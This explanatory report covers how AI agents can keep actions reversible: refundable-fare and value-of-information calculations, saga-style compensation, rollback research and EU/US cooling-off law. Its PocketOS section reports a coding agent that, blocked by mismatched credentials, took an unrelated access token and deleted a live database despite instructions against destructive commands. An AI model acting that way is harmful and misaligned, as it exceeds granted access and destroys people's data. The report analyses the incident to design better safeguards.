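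The refundable fare is worth paying for only if the user can learn that the visit is off while refunds are still available. If the airline stops giving refunds two days before departure and this host always cancels on the morning of the visit, the extra €40 gains the user nothing. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a version of this for planning agents: keeping a second plan open improves on the best single plan only if the agent observes something before the irreversible outcome that changes its best next step. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent's stored records. A route back to the original source is worth keeping when the expected benefit of using it exceeds the upfront burden of keeping it.

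A fixed impact penalty can't match this threshold for every user. The right penalty for giving up the refund is €240*p*, which is €12 for a traveller who cancels 5% of her trips and €120 for one who cancels half of them. If the designer sets the penalty at €48, the agent buys the first traveller refundable tickets, which cost her €28 more per trip on average than non-refundable ones would. At €30, it buys the second traveller non-refundable tickets, and she pays an average of €80 more per trip than she would with refundable ones. AUP has the same weakness if its weight λ doesn't depend on how likely the user is to change course.

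The penalty needs no estimate of *p*, and it gives some protection to things the designer forgot, such as the shared folder. It seems sensible to use the calculation for familiar choices, such as fares, and a penalty or a rule for the rest.

### Asking or keeping options open

The agent could also ask the user how likely the trip is to go ahead. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the value of a question as the expected result of the agent's best choice after hearing the answer, minus that of its best choice now. The agent asks when this value outweighs the time and effort the question takes from the user.

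In the flight example, suppose the agent thinks the trip has a 20% chance of falling through. If it doesn't ask the user, its best choice is the refundable ticket, at an expected cost of €192. The value of asking depends on what the user knows.

| What the user knows | Expected cost after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the trip is going ahead | 0.8 × 200 = €160 | €32 |
| Whether the chance of cancellation is 5% or 35% (equally likely) | ½ × 200 + ½ × 156 = €178 | €14 |
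| No more than the agent | €192 | €0 |

If the host has already called off the visit and the user hasn't updated her calendar, asking her whether it's still on helps more than buying a refundable ticket. If the host won't decide until Friday, nobody knows yet, and only the refundable ticket helps. In the middle row, the agent needs both. It asks the user first, then buys a refundable ticket if her answer suggests the plan is uncertain.

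The user can also correct the agent after it acts. REVOIR, a system Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, accounts for this. It estimates the value of asking first and of acting now, and asks only if asking has the higher value. The value of acting now includes what the agent could gain by trying again after a correction, minus the burden of that correction on the user. An irreversible action allows no second try, so that gain disappears and asking looks better.

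In tests on ambiguous questions with a small language model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than competing methods. In a simulated kitchen, where the user could not correct the result, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. Extra reasoning was not a substitute, since one model asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low".

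These results come from simulated users, and the test with corrections involved written answers, which are easy to replace. Nobody has shown that REVOIR makes the same trade-off well with purchases or deleted files. It also looks only one step ahead, so it could miss an irreversible step later in the task.

Dong and colleagues apply the same fixed penalty to every question, which is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that several tasks may compete for one person's attention, so a question about the flight can delay an answer about something more important. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier studies of office work which found that the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. An agent with other work to do can continue while it waits, starting with the reversible steps. It can archive the itineraries and draft the email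 while the user thinks about the ticket. As Zhai and colleagues note, doing the reversible steps first also leaves her with less to lose if she changes her mind.

### When to commit

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that an irreversible investment is worth making now only if the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Suppose an agent is booking a flight for a user whose host will confirm the trip on Friday. Only nonrefundable tickets are left, and the fare will rise from €200 to €300 by then. With a 20% chance of cancellation, waiting costs 0.8 × 300 = €240 on average, compared with €200 for buying today, so the agent should buy today. If the flight might sell out before Friday, the user could also lose the trip by waiting, and that can't be undone either.

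Heyes and Kapur add a drawback of postponing that models of a single decision leave out. An organisation can carry out only so many projects at once, so a project it postpones has to compete with later ones. It may never return to the postponed project, or may do so in place of a better one. They find that this justifies deciding somewhat earlier than option value alone would suggest, to "keep a clear desk", and that the case is stronger when the organisation expects important projects to come next. Their model is about planners, but a user whose agent leaves her with a dozen provisional bookings has much the same problem. She has to remember each refund deadline, and if she misses one, she can no longer cancel that booking for a refund.

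The reversible option sometimes costs more than it saves. A consultant who flies 50 times a year and cancels 5% of her trips would spend €10,000 on non-refundable tickets and an average of €11,400 on refundable ones, so an agent that always bought refundable tickets would cost her an average of €1,400 more a year.

The user may also have made up her mind. If she says "buy the cheap one, I'm going whatever happens", she has told the agent that cancellation is unlikely and that she accepts the loss if she is wrong. The agent can reasonably mention the refundable fare once, but buying it against her instructions would replace her judgement with its own.

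### Whose attitude to risk

The one-sixth threshold applies only if the user cares solely about the average cost. Some people would pay €28 more on average to avoid any chance of wasting €200, and others would gamble on the cheap fare even at *p* = 0.3. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to handle this. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, developers set each tool's attitude to risk, and users choose among the tools.

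If the agent doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak would have it assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop and fix the belts, even if that makes them late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. They reproduce a Charles Schwab table in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The worst loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one, but a saver whose adviser chose the conservative portfolio without asking would have good reason to complain.

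Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whose decision it is. An agent acting for one user should be able to share her aversion to risk. But a developer is in effect making the same choice thousands of times, so indifference to risk almost certainly gives the better total. Even the consultant's 50 flights are enough for this to hold. If her cancellations are independent, refundable tickets would save her money only in a year with nine or more cancellations, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. The argument is much weaker for someone who flies once a year, because other users' savings don't repay her €200. It also fails if one fault makes many agents choose badly at the same time.

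So for small, repeated purchases, judging by average cost is a reasonable default, provided the user can change it. Buchak's case for caution is stronger for a large one-off purchase. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a menu of travel assistants with different attitudes to risk, each with a published record of how many flights its users missed and how long they spent in airports. Users could compare these records before choosing how cautious an assistant they want.

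### Fixed limits

All these calculations use probabilities that the agent has to guess. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals, but less so when diagnosing diseases. Their method still matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One exception was a game in which the penalty for asking questions was so high that never asking was best, but their agent asked anyway.

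A wrong estimate of *p* costs little when the agent is choosing a fare. If it thinks *p* is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, it buys the wrong ticket and costs the user €16 on average. If it thinks *p* is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, the average cost is €32. The estimate matters much more with rare disasters. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing €1 million has an expected cost of €100, and a one-in-a-million chance has an expected cost of €1. A shortcut that saves €40 is worth taking only in the second case, but an agent has no experience that would distinguish the two.

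Other losses have no obvious price. The user might not be able to say how much keeping the meeting with the competitor secret is worth, and if the agent made up a figure, its decision would be arbitrary.

Fixed limits avoid both problems. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should consult a person before acting whenever it has no guaranteed way to undo the action at an acceptable cost. An approved budget for cancellation fees is one such limit. Under this rule, the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely the user is to regret the action.

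If the rule applied to every action, though, it would also stop the agent from sending a thank-you note. A workable limit has to cover only severe losses, for example by requiring approval before the agent sends client records outside the company or commits more than a month's income. It also can't rule out every chance of disaster. As Clatterbuck and colleagues observe, society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, and people disagree about how far over the speed limit counts as reckless. Somebody therefore has to list the unacceptable losses, though the list can be fairly short if it covers only catastrophes.

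Other people bear some of the losses too, and the user's willingness to take risks doesn't entitle her to risk their interests. She can reasonably raise a limit that protects only her own money, but not one that protects her colleagues' salary records. Even reversible actions can harm others. When the agent holds four refundable hotel rooms so that the user can choose one, other travellers can't book the remaining three, and the hotels may fail to resell them. An agent that considers only its user's losses will therefore keep too many options open.

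## Building undo into the system around an agent

Even an agent that weighs its choices well will sometimes book the wrong week or fail halfway through a task. The software around it then has to get the user back to an acceptable position, which requires preparation before the agent acts. Most of the methods for this come from databases.

An ordinary database transaction locks the records it uses until it finishes, so that all of its changes take effect or none do. If the job runs for hours, shorter jobs have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga, and giving each one a compensating transaction. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the steps and *C*ᵢ compensates for *T*ᵢ, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

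*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

Either the job completes, or it fails after step *j* and the system compensates for the finished steps, starting with the latest. The drawback is that other people can see each step as soon as it finishes. A colleague might notice a flight in the user's calendar and rearrange a meeting around it, and cancelling the flight later does not put the meeting back.

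### The work trip as a saga

Suppose the agent has four things to do for the Lisbon trip. The system around it prepares a way to undo each one before the agent acts.

| Step | What the system prepares | If a later step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the old itineraries | A list of where each file was | Move the files back |
| Book the flight | The booking number and the airline's cancellation command | Cancel for €20 |
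| Book the hotel | The booking number and the deadline for free cancellation | Cancel for free |
| Email the host | A draft, which waits in an outbox | Delete the draft |

Building in undo starts with saving the earlier state. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a runtime, the software that carries out a model's actions, that lets the user review what the agent did and reverse it if necessary. The design is based on the idea that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposed command. Where a service has no undo of its own, the runtime may be able to supply one, for example by keeping a copy of an email before deleting it. Saving everything at every step uses a lot of resources, so the paper suggests grouping actions and saving the state only at certain points. The user could then return to those points, but not to every moment in between.

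Checking afterwards works only if the user looks while undo is still possible. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on an agent's actions often arrives late, when other work may already depend on those actions. For actions that can't be undone, they rely on permissions to limit the damage, such as letting the agent read email but not send it. They also count deleting a sent Slack message as an undo, though deletion doesn't fully undo a message that somebody has already read.

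An agent can try some changes in a private copy first, such as reorganising the shared folder, and the user can compares the copy with the original before accepting them. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services offer lightweight copies too, so that several agents can try changes separately and a final merge shows where they conflict. It also proposes that services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task and reverse everything connected with it on request. An airline that did this could cancel the ticket, the seat and the extra bag together. Without such cooperation from outside services, the agent can test the folder changes but not the booking.

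The email should go last. *Janus* (2026) describes several systems from 2026 that hold outgoing actions in an outbox and release them only once the rest of the task has succeeded. If the hotel is full, the system never sends the host the email about the visit. One of these systems, Cordon, also ties the user's approval to one action, one destination and one period of time, so the agent can't reuse permission to email the host for a message to somebody else. But an outbox doesn't improve the message, so if the draft mentions the competitor and every booking succeeds, the system will send the secret unless somebody reads the draft during the wait.

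The system also has to log each action before carrying it out. If the system crashes after the airline accepts the booking but before logging it, the user owns a ticket that the system has no record of and so won't cancel. *Janus* therefore holds each action until a record of it is safely in storage.

Even then, the log may not show whether the action happened. If the connection drops while the agent is booking, the airline may or may not have issued a ticket, and trying again could buy a second one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message alone does not prove that nothing happened. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to the request, which the airline stores so that it can recognise a repeat. The agent's side can't provide this protection alone, because the airline has to check the number.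 *Agent libOS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a range of earlier systems, all of which needed more than a local log to make guarantees about outside effects. If the airline doesn't check for repeats, the agent should look for an existing booking before it tries again.

### Running the compensating actions

If the hotel booking fails, the system deletes the draft, cancels the flight and moves the files back, and the user loses €20. She would have lost nothing if the agent had booked the hotel first, because that booking is free to cancel. When the steps can go in any order, it makes sense to start with those that are cheapest to undo.

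Compensation undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a flight and then paid for a seat on it may need to keep the booking open until the seat is refunded. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) keeps the order unambiguous by making each outside call only after the previous one finishes. This is slow when the steps are unrelated. According to *Janus*, a system called Atomix instead tracks which steps depend on which and requires reverse order only for those, so it could cancel an unrelated hotel and flight in either order.

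A compensating action can itself fail. An airline's site may be down when the agent tries to cancel a booking, or the agent may have permission to book but not to cancel. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses the permission problem by having any rule that authorises an action also authorise its compensation. It has no equally simple solution for several agents working at once, because undoing one agent's steps may require coordinating with the others.

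A person or a program must also decide which action compensates for which. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to teams of language-model agents that plan together, and added independent checks on their output and a way to preserve context between steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM prompts a language model to find the compensating tool and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. A model that recalls the wrong booking number could cancel next month's flight instead of the one to Lisbon. The table above avoids this by storing the number and the command when the agent makes the booking, but a developer then has to specify the cancellation command for every tool.

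Few systems do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (about 6%).

The user may also change her mind when nothing has failed. Zhai and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this, the Revision Absorber. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, and undoes what it can of everything since. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as much finished work.

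Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest point to return to, but only among plans that undo everything after a single point. If the agent books a flight and then a hotel, and the user asks for a later flight on the same day, the algorithm also cancels the hotel, even though that booking still suits her. The published version also undoes steps from earliest to latest, the reverse of a saga's order, so it could fail when a later step depends on an earlier one.

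### Testing whether undo works

An undo command can run without an error and still destroy someone's work. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy of a whole file erases any edit a colleague has made since. A merge can preserve that edit if it doesn't overlap with the agent's. They also tried a simpler guard that restored the file only if nobody had edited it after the agent. The guard never erased later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place once a colleague had edited the file. When the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, it treated the agent's edit as irreversible and withheld it.

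They ran similar tests on Git, a program that saves successive versions of files as "commits", and on SQLite, a small database. Each row of the table covers two sample texts, which gave the same result.

| What the agent did | What happened next | How they undid it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a commit | Nothing | Stepped back one commit | Everything returned |
| Saved a commit during an unfinished merge | Nothing | Stepped back one commit | The files returned, but Git lost its record of the merge |
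| Saved a commit | A colleague saved another | Stepped back one commit | The colleague's commit left the branch and the agent's stayed |
| Created a table | A colleague added a row | Deleted the table | The colleague's row disappeared |
| Changed a row | Nothing | Used the database's rollback command | No effect, because the change was already final |
| Changed a row | A colleague changed a different row | Wrote the saved value back, if the agent's value was still there | The row returned and the colleague's change survived |
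| Changed a row | A colleague changed the same row | Same as above | The colleague's value stayed |

The lost merge record is easy to miss because the files look right. If the user then commits, the history won't show that the commit combined two people's versions, which can cause confusing conflicts later.

The deleted table is more worrying. Afterwards the database matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared the two states would have passed even though the colleague's row was lost. A useful test has to check that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

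Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text in a plain text box when a closed tab was reopened, but not after the whole browser had restarted. A draft that the page had saved locally survived the restart. An agent that counts on "reopen closed tab" to recover unsaved text can therefore lose it if the browser restarts first.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. In every case, the colleague finished editing before the undo began. Edits made during an undo are probably harder to protect.

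### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when mismatched credentials blocked it. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, in nine seconds.

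The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the agent misjudged what it was deleting, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in July. The agent's instructions also told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model and that the services it connects to must enforce the limits.

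Crane wrote his post before the data came back, and Railway disputes parts of it. He believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the volume they were meant to protect. A warning in Railway's documentation supported him: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." But in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab maintains that the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Railway has since added a delay before backups are deleted, which suggests the agent's command did affect them in some way.

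At least one copy of the data survived. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then, Crane had spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether recovery was possible.

The two sides also disagree about the token, which Crane had created to manage web domains. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project or environment, but accepted that Railway's design made the broadest kind the easiest to create. In both versions, a token made for a minor task could delete the company's main database.

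Railway already had a 48-hour undo window for volumes deleted through its website, but the same request sent through the API deleted the volume at once. Railway knew about the difference. In its support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a deletion on 13 April, an employee told another customer that API deletions were permanent and that the window applied only to the website. Agents mostly use the API, so they didn't get the protection that the window gave people, who mostly use the website.

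Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains how the window works. The system marks the volume with a deletion time, emails the administrators and waits. If somebody cancels, it restores the volume; otherwise, it destroys the data. If the process fails, the system removes the mark and reports the error.

The simplified code in that article has two weak points for a system that agents use. First, it deletes the volume immediately if a request lacks either the instruction to delay or the user's identity. Delaying whenever information is missing would be safer. Second, it accepts a signal that ends the wait early and deletes the volume, so an agent whose token allowed it to send that signal could skip the wait.

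By 1 May, Railway (2026) had also applied the 48-hour window to deletions through the API. This would have let Crane cancel the deletion, since he noticed it within ten minutes. It would not help a company whose agent deletes a volume on Friday evening if nobody reads the warning email until Monday. Protection against losses that people discover late has to come from backups, which the agent's credentials should not be able to delete or overwrite. A company can do this by keeping a copy under a separate account whose token is never stored on a machine where the agent works.

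### Returning the agent without returning the world

Reloading an agent from a saved copy of its memory changes nothing outside the agent. If the copy was saved just before the agent booked a flight, the ticket still exists but the reloaded agent has no record of it, so it may buy another. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that guards against this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what a reloaded agent may repeat. The record has to stay outside the saved memory, or reloading would erase it too.

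Nor can any rollback reach a host who has already read the email about the competitor.

A full rollback restores the agent as well as its surroundings, so the agent forgets why it failed and may fail again in the same way. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to restore the surroundings while letting the agent keep what it learned from the failure. The agent can request a rollback, and a reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, checks progress at intervals. If the reviewer decides to go back, a further step picks the latest saved point that removes the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

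After a rollback, the system sorts what the agent learned by whether it is still true. Suppose the agent booked a hotel, then discovered that its reception closes at 9 p.m. and realised that the user lands at 10. Once the booking is undone, the agent should remember the closing time but must not carry over the belief that the user has a room. The system also records why the attempt failed and which steps had worked, marked as history rather than as the current state.

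Yu and colleagues tested the method with three language models on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. It had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of task type and model. For the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, they also tested the method's two halves separately.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% |
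| Keeps the lesson, no rollback | 70.5% |
| Rolls back, forgets the lesson | 69.4% |
| Rolls back and keeps the lesson | 76.8% |

Each half alone added less than three percentage points, but together they added almost nine. Rollback can also do harm. An earlier method, GA-Rollback, completed 53.5% of the same tasks, well below the agent with no recovery method. It rolled back about three times per task, compared with 0.9 for the new method, and may have done worse partly because it went back too often and abandoned attempts that would have worked.

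The evidence on timing is less clear. Varying the interval between reviews raised the success rate from 69.0% to 76.8% when the agent could also request a rollback, but lowered it from 74.5% to 72.3% when only the scheduled reviews could trigger one. Chance could account for some of these differences.

The researchers could restore the environment in all of these tasks, and for the tool-based questions they also reverted any files the agent had created or changed. An agent working with a real airline and a real inbox could also keep its lessons, but it could retry only the steps that the system can undo.

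## How cooling-off and withdrawal rights work

An agent can cancel a flight or a hotel room only if the company accepts the cancellation. For some purchases, the law requires the company to accept it. Lawmakers must decide which purchases to cover, how long the buyer has to cancel, and who pays if the goods lose value in the meantime. Three long-standing sets of rules settle these points differently.

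The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) updates a 1972 US rule on sales made away from the seller's premises. The Truth in Lending Act, a US consumer credit law, lets homeowners rescind certain loans secured on their home. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU on consumer rights* (2011) gives consumers a right to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or on the doorstep. Because it is a directive, each member state must write its rules into national law.

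| | US rule on sales away from the seller's premises | US rule on home-secured loans | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three business days | Three business days | 14 days |
| Starts from | The sale | The last of the loan's closing, the notice and the cost figures | Delivery of goods, or agreement on a service |
| If the buyer gets no notice | The rule sets no longer period | Up to three years | Up to 12 months more |
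| During the period | The seller may deliver and take payment | The lender must hold the money back | The trader may usually deliver and take payment |
| Giving up the right in advance | Only in an emergency | Only in a financial emergency | Not allowed, though starting a download can end the right |

### When the period starts

The US cooling-off rule covers sales at the buyer's home and in places such as hotel rooms, fairgrounds, restaurants and workplaces, according to Lexaris' copy of the regulation, *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*. It applies even if the buyer invited the seller. The price must be at least $25 for a sale at the buyer's home and $130 anywhere else. The rule excludes sales made entirely by post or phone, and the Federal Trade Commission interprets this exclusion to include sales made entirely over the internet. A traveller who orders a suitcase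 from a US website therefore gets no cooling-off period under this rule, though the shop may offer returns.

The loan rule applies when a lender takes a security interest (a claim on the property if the borrower doesn't repay) in the borrower's main home. A loan to buy the home is exempt. The three days start only when the loan has closed and the borrower has received both a notice of the right and the main cost figures, such as the annual percentage rate, so a lender that is slow with the notice has to wait longer. In an example from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission*, the loan closes on Friday 1 June and the notice arrives on Monday 4 June, so the borrower can cancel until midnight on Thursday 7 June.

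Under the EU directive, the 14-day withdrawal period for goods starts when the buyer receives them. If one order arrives in several deliveries, it starts when the last item arrives. For a service or a download, it starts when the two sides agree to the contract. Member states may allow 30 days for sales made during uninvited home visits or on excursions that a trader organises to sell things.

### Notice, and what follows without it

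Under the US sales rule, set out in the federal eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, the seller must tell the buyer about the right aloud and print it in bold type near the space for the signature. The seller must use the language of the sales talk, so a seller who pitches in Spanish can't explain the right only in an English contract. The buyer also gets two copies of a cancellation form with the deadline filled in, one to send and one to keep. Leaving any of this out is an unfair and deceptive practice, and the authorities can pursue the seller for it, but the rule doesn't give the buyer extra time. State laws can be more generous to the buyer.

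The loan rule instead gives more time to a borrower who never receives the notice or the cost figures. Under the eCFR's *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission*, that borrower can cancel until three years after closing or until the home is sold or transferred, whichever comes first. The lender must give two copies of the notice to every owner whose share of the home is collateral for the loan, including a spouse who owns part of the home but didn't sign the loan. Any one owner can cancel for all of them.

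The EU directive also gives buyers extra time when the trader omits the required notice, but the trader can shorten it by sending the notice late. Suppose a suitcase arrives on 2 March 2026. The buyer can withdraw until 16 March if she was given proper notice, and until 16 March 2027 if she wasn't. If the trader informs her on 10 June 2026, her right ends 14 days later, on 24 June. A trader who discovers the mistake therefore has a good reason to correct it quickly.

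A 2023 amendment to the EU directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, gives consumers more protection in financial contracts made at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. If the consumer received the required information less than a day before committing herself, the trader must remind her between one and seven days afterwards that she can withdraw and explain how. If the trader never told her about the right, the usual limit of 12 months and 14 days on withdrawing does not apply.

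### How the buyer uses the right

None of the three regimes requires a reason. Under both US rules, the buyer or borrower has to cancel in writing. Under the EU directive, a consumer can use a standard form or make any other clear statement, and only has to send it before the deadline. But she has to be able to prove that she withdrew, which can be difficult if she did so by phone.

Since 19 June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an electronic withdrawal function. It must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available and easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives or confirms her name, the contract and where to send the acknowledgement, then presses a second button to submit her withdrawal. The trader must then promptly send her an acknowledgement with the content of her statement and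 the date and time she submitted it, which gives her the proof she needs.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the reasons for this design. Withdrawing should be as easy as buying, so a trader can't make a customer who bought through the website download an app to withdraw. A customer who has already logged in should not have to identify herself again. The second button is there to prevent accidental withdrawals. The trader may also let a customer withdraw from part of an order, for example to keep one of two suitcases.

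ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* explains that the function adds to the older methods, so consumers can still withdraw by form or email. The function does not create any new right to withdraw. Its introduction was uneven because each country has to impose the duty on traders through its own law. In June 2026, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that Belgium had not yet passed the necessary law.

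### How each side gets back what it gave

When an EU buyer withdraws, the trader has 14 days to refund the price and the cost of standard delivery. If she chose express delivery, she loses the extra charge. She has 14 days to send the goods back and normally pays the postage. The trader may hold the refund until the goods arrive or she proves she has posted them.

Under European Union law, she also pays for any value the goods lose because she handled them more than she needed to in order to establish their "nature, characteristics and functioning". Suppose the suitcase cost €120. She can open it, try the lock and see whether her clothes fit without owing anything, even if the seller can no longer sell it as new. If she takes it to Lisbon and the scuffs lower its value by another €40, she can still withdraw, but she owes the seller €40. If the seller never told her about her right to withdraw,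 she owes nothing for the scuffs.

A similar calculation applies to services. If she asks for a 30-day online course costing €90 to start immediately and withdraws after ten days, she pays €30. She pays nothing if she didn't expressly ask for the early start, or if the trader didn't tell her about her right to withdraw or about this charge.

Withdrawal can end other contracts too. If the luggage shop arranged for another company to supply a tracking service for the suitcase, that contract ends automatically when she withdraws from the purchase.

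The US sales rule puts more of the work on the seller. The seller has ten business days to refund the buyer and return anything she traded in. She only has to make the goods available at her home, in substantially the condition she received them in. If the seller doesn't collect them within 20 days, she can keep them. The seller also can't sell her debt to a finance company until midnight on the fifth business day. Otherwise, a company that had nothing to do with the sale might already be entitled to her payments by the time she cancelled.

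The loan rule avoids most of these problems because the lender must not pay out the money until the three days are over and the lender is reasonably sure that the borrower hasn't cancelled. In the meantime, the lender may prepare the cheque or place the money in escrow, where a third party holds it. If the borrower cancels in time, there is usually little to return. The waiting period works much like an outbox that holds an agent's email until the rest of the task has succeeded.

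If the borrower cancels after the lender has paid out, which can happen when the notice was missing, the lender first has 20 days to give up its claim on the home and return what the borrower paid, including broker and appraisal fees. Only then does the borrower have to repay the loan. If builders have already used materials that came with the loan, she can pay their reasonable value instead of returning them. A court can change this sequence. An EU buyer generally has to send the goods back before she can insist on a refund. In both cases, the law determines which side has to take the risk of giving something up first.

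### What the right does not cover

For the Lisbon trip, the EU right of withdrawal would cover the suitcase but not the flight or the hotel. It excludes passenger transport, and it also excludes hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure services booked for specific dates. The €20 cancellation fee on the flight and the free cancellation of the hotel come from the companies' own terms, which they can change for the next booking. An agent that assumed every online purchase in Europe could be cancelled within 14 days would be wrong about the most expensive parts of the trip.

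The 2011 directive excludes hotels because, according to its original preamble, the trader sets capacity aside and may find it hard to fill after a withdrawal. Most of the other exclusions also concern things that lose much of their value to the seller once the buyer has had them, such as goods made to the buyer's specifications, food that spoils quickly, newspapers, and sealed software that the buyer has opened. Goods and services whose price follows the financial markets are excluded for a different reason. A buyer who could cancel an order for gold within 14 days would keep the gold if the price rose and return it if it fell.

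A buyer loses the right to withdraw once a download or stream begins, but for paid content this happens only if she expressly agreed to an immediate start, acknowledged that she would lose the right, and received a confirmation from the trader. If any of these steps is missing, she can still withdraw and owes nothing for what she has already downloaded or streamed.

Apart from such cases, EU consumers can't give up the right, and a contract term that says otherwise doesn't bind them. The US rules allow a waiver in an emergency, such as a burst pipe that can't wait three days for repair. Under the sales rule, the homeowner must have contacted the seller herself and must describe the emergency in her own handwriting. Under the loan rule, every owner entitled to cancel must sign a dated statement, and the lender can't supply a printed form. If it could, the form would probably end up in every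 pile of loan papers, and borrowers would sign it with everything else.

### The 24-hour rule for flights

US law gives many air travellers a short time to reconsider. Under the eCFR's *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*, an airline must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare for at least 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within that time without penalty. This applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure, presumably because the airline still has time to sell the seat. The Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2011) introduced the rule for US and foreign airlines. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013), it is unfair and deceptive for an airline to hide the rule from a traveller who asks about it.

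The duty applies to airlines, so a travel agency's website may have different terms. The airline also chooses whether to offer free holds or cancellation, so a traveller who pays immediately, expecting to be able to cancel, may find that the airline offers only free holds.

A one-day window can still save a good deal of money. In the earlier fare example, a traveller with a 20% chance of cancelling paid €192 on average for a €240 refundable ticket. Suppose she is flying from New York, the 24-hour rule applies, and her host will confirm the visit tomorrow morning. She can hold or buy the €200 non-refundable fare today and drop it if the host says no, at an average cost of 0.8 × 200 = €160. If the host decides after the 24 hours are up, the rule doesn't help her.

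### Why the law lets people change their minds

The oldest reason for cooling-off periods is sales pressure. When the Federal Trade Commission adopted its rule in 1972, it cited salespeople who lied to get through the door, misrepresented the goods, and charged high prices for poor quality. Commenters on the 2015 update described customers who signed just to get a salesperson to leave. A cooling-off period lets these customers reconsider after the salesperson has gone.

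This reason also explains the two price thresholds. The Commission proposed raising the minimum price from $25 to $130 for all sales, to account for inflation since 1972. Most commenters objected. The Commission kept the $25 minimum for sales in the home, where it saw strong evidence of pressure, and raised the minimum elsewhere, partly to spare people such as souvenir sellers and farmers' market stallholders the paperwork.

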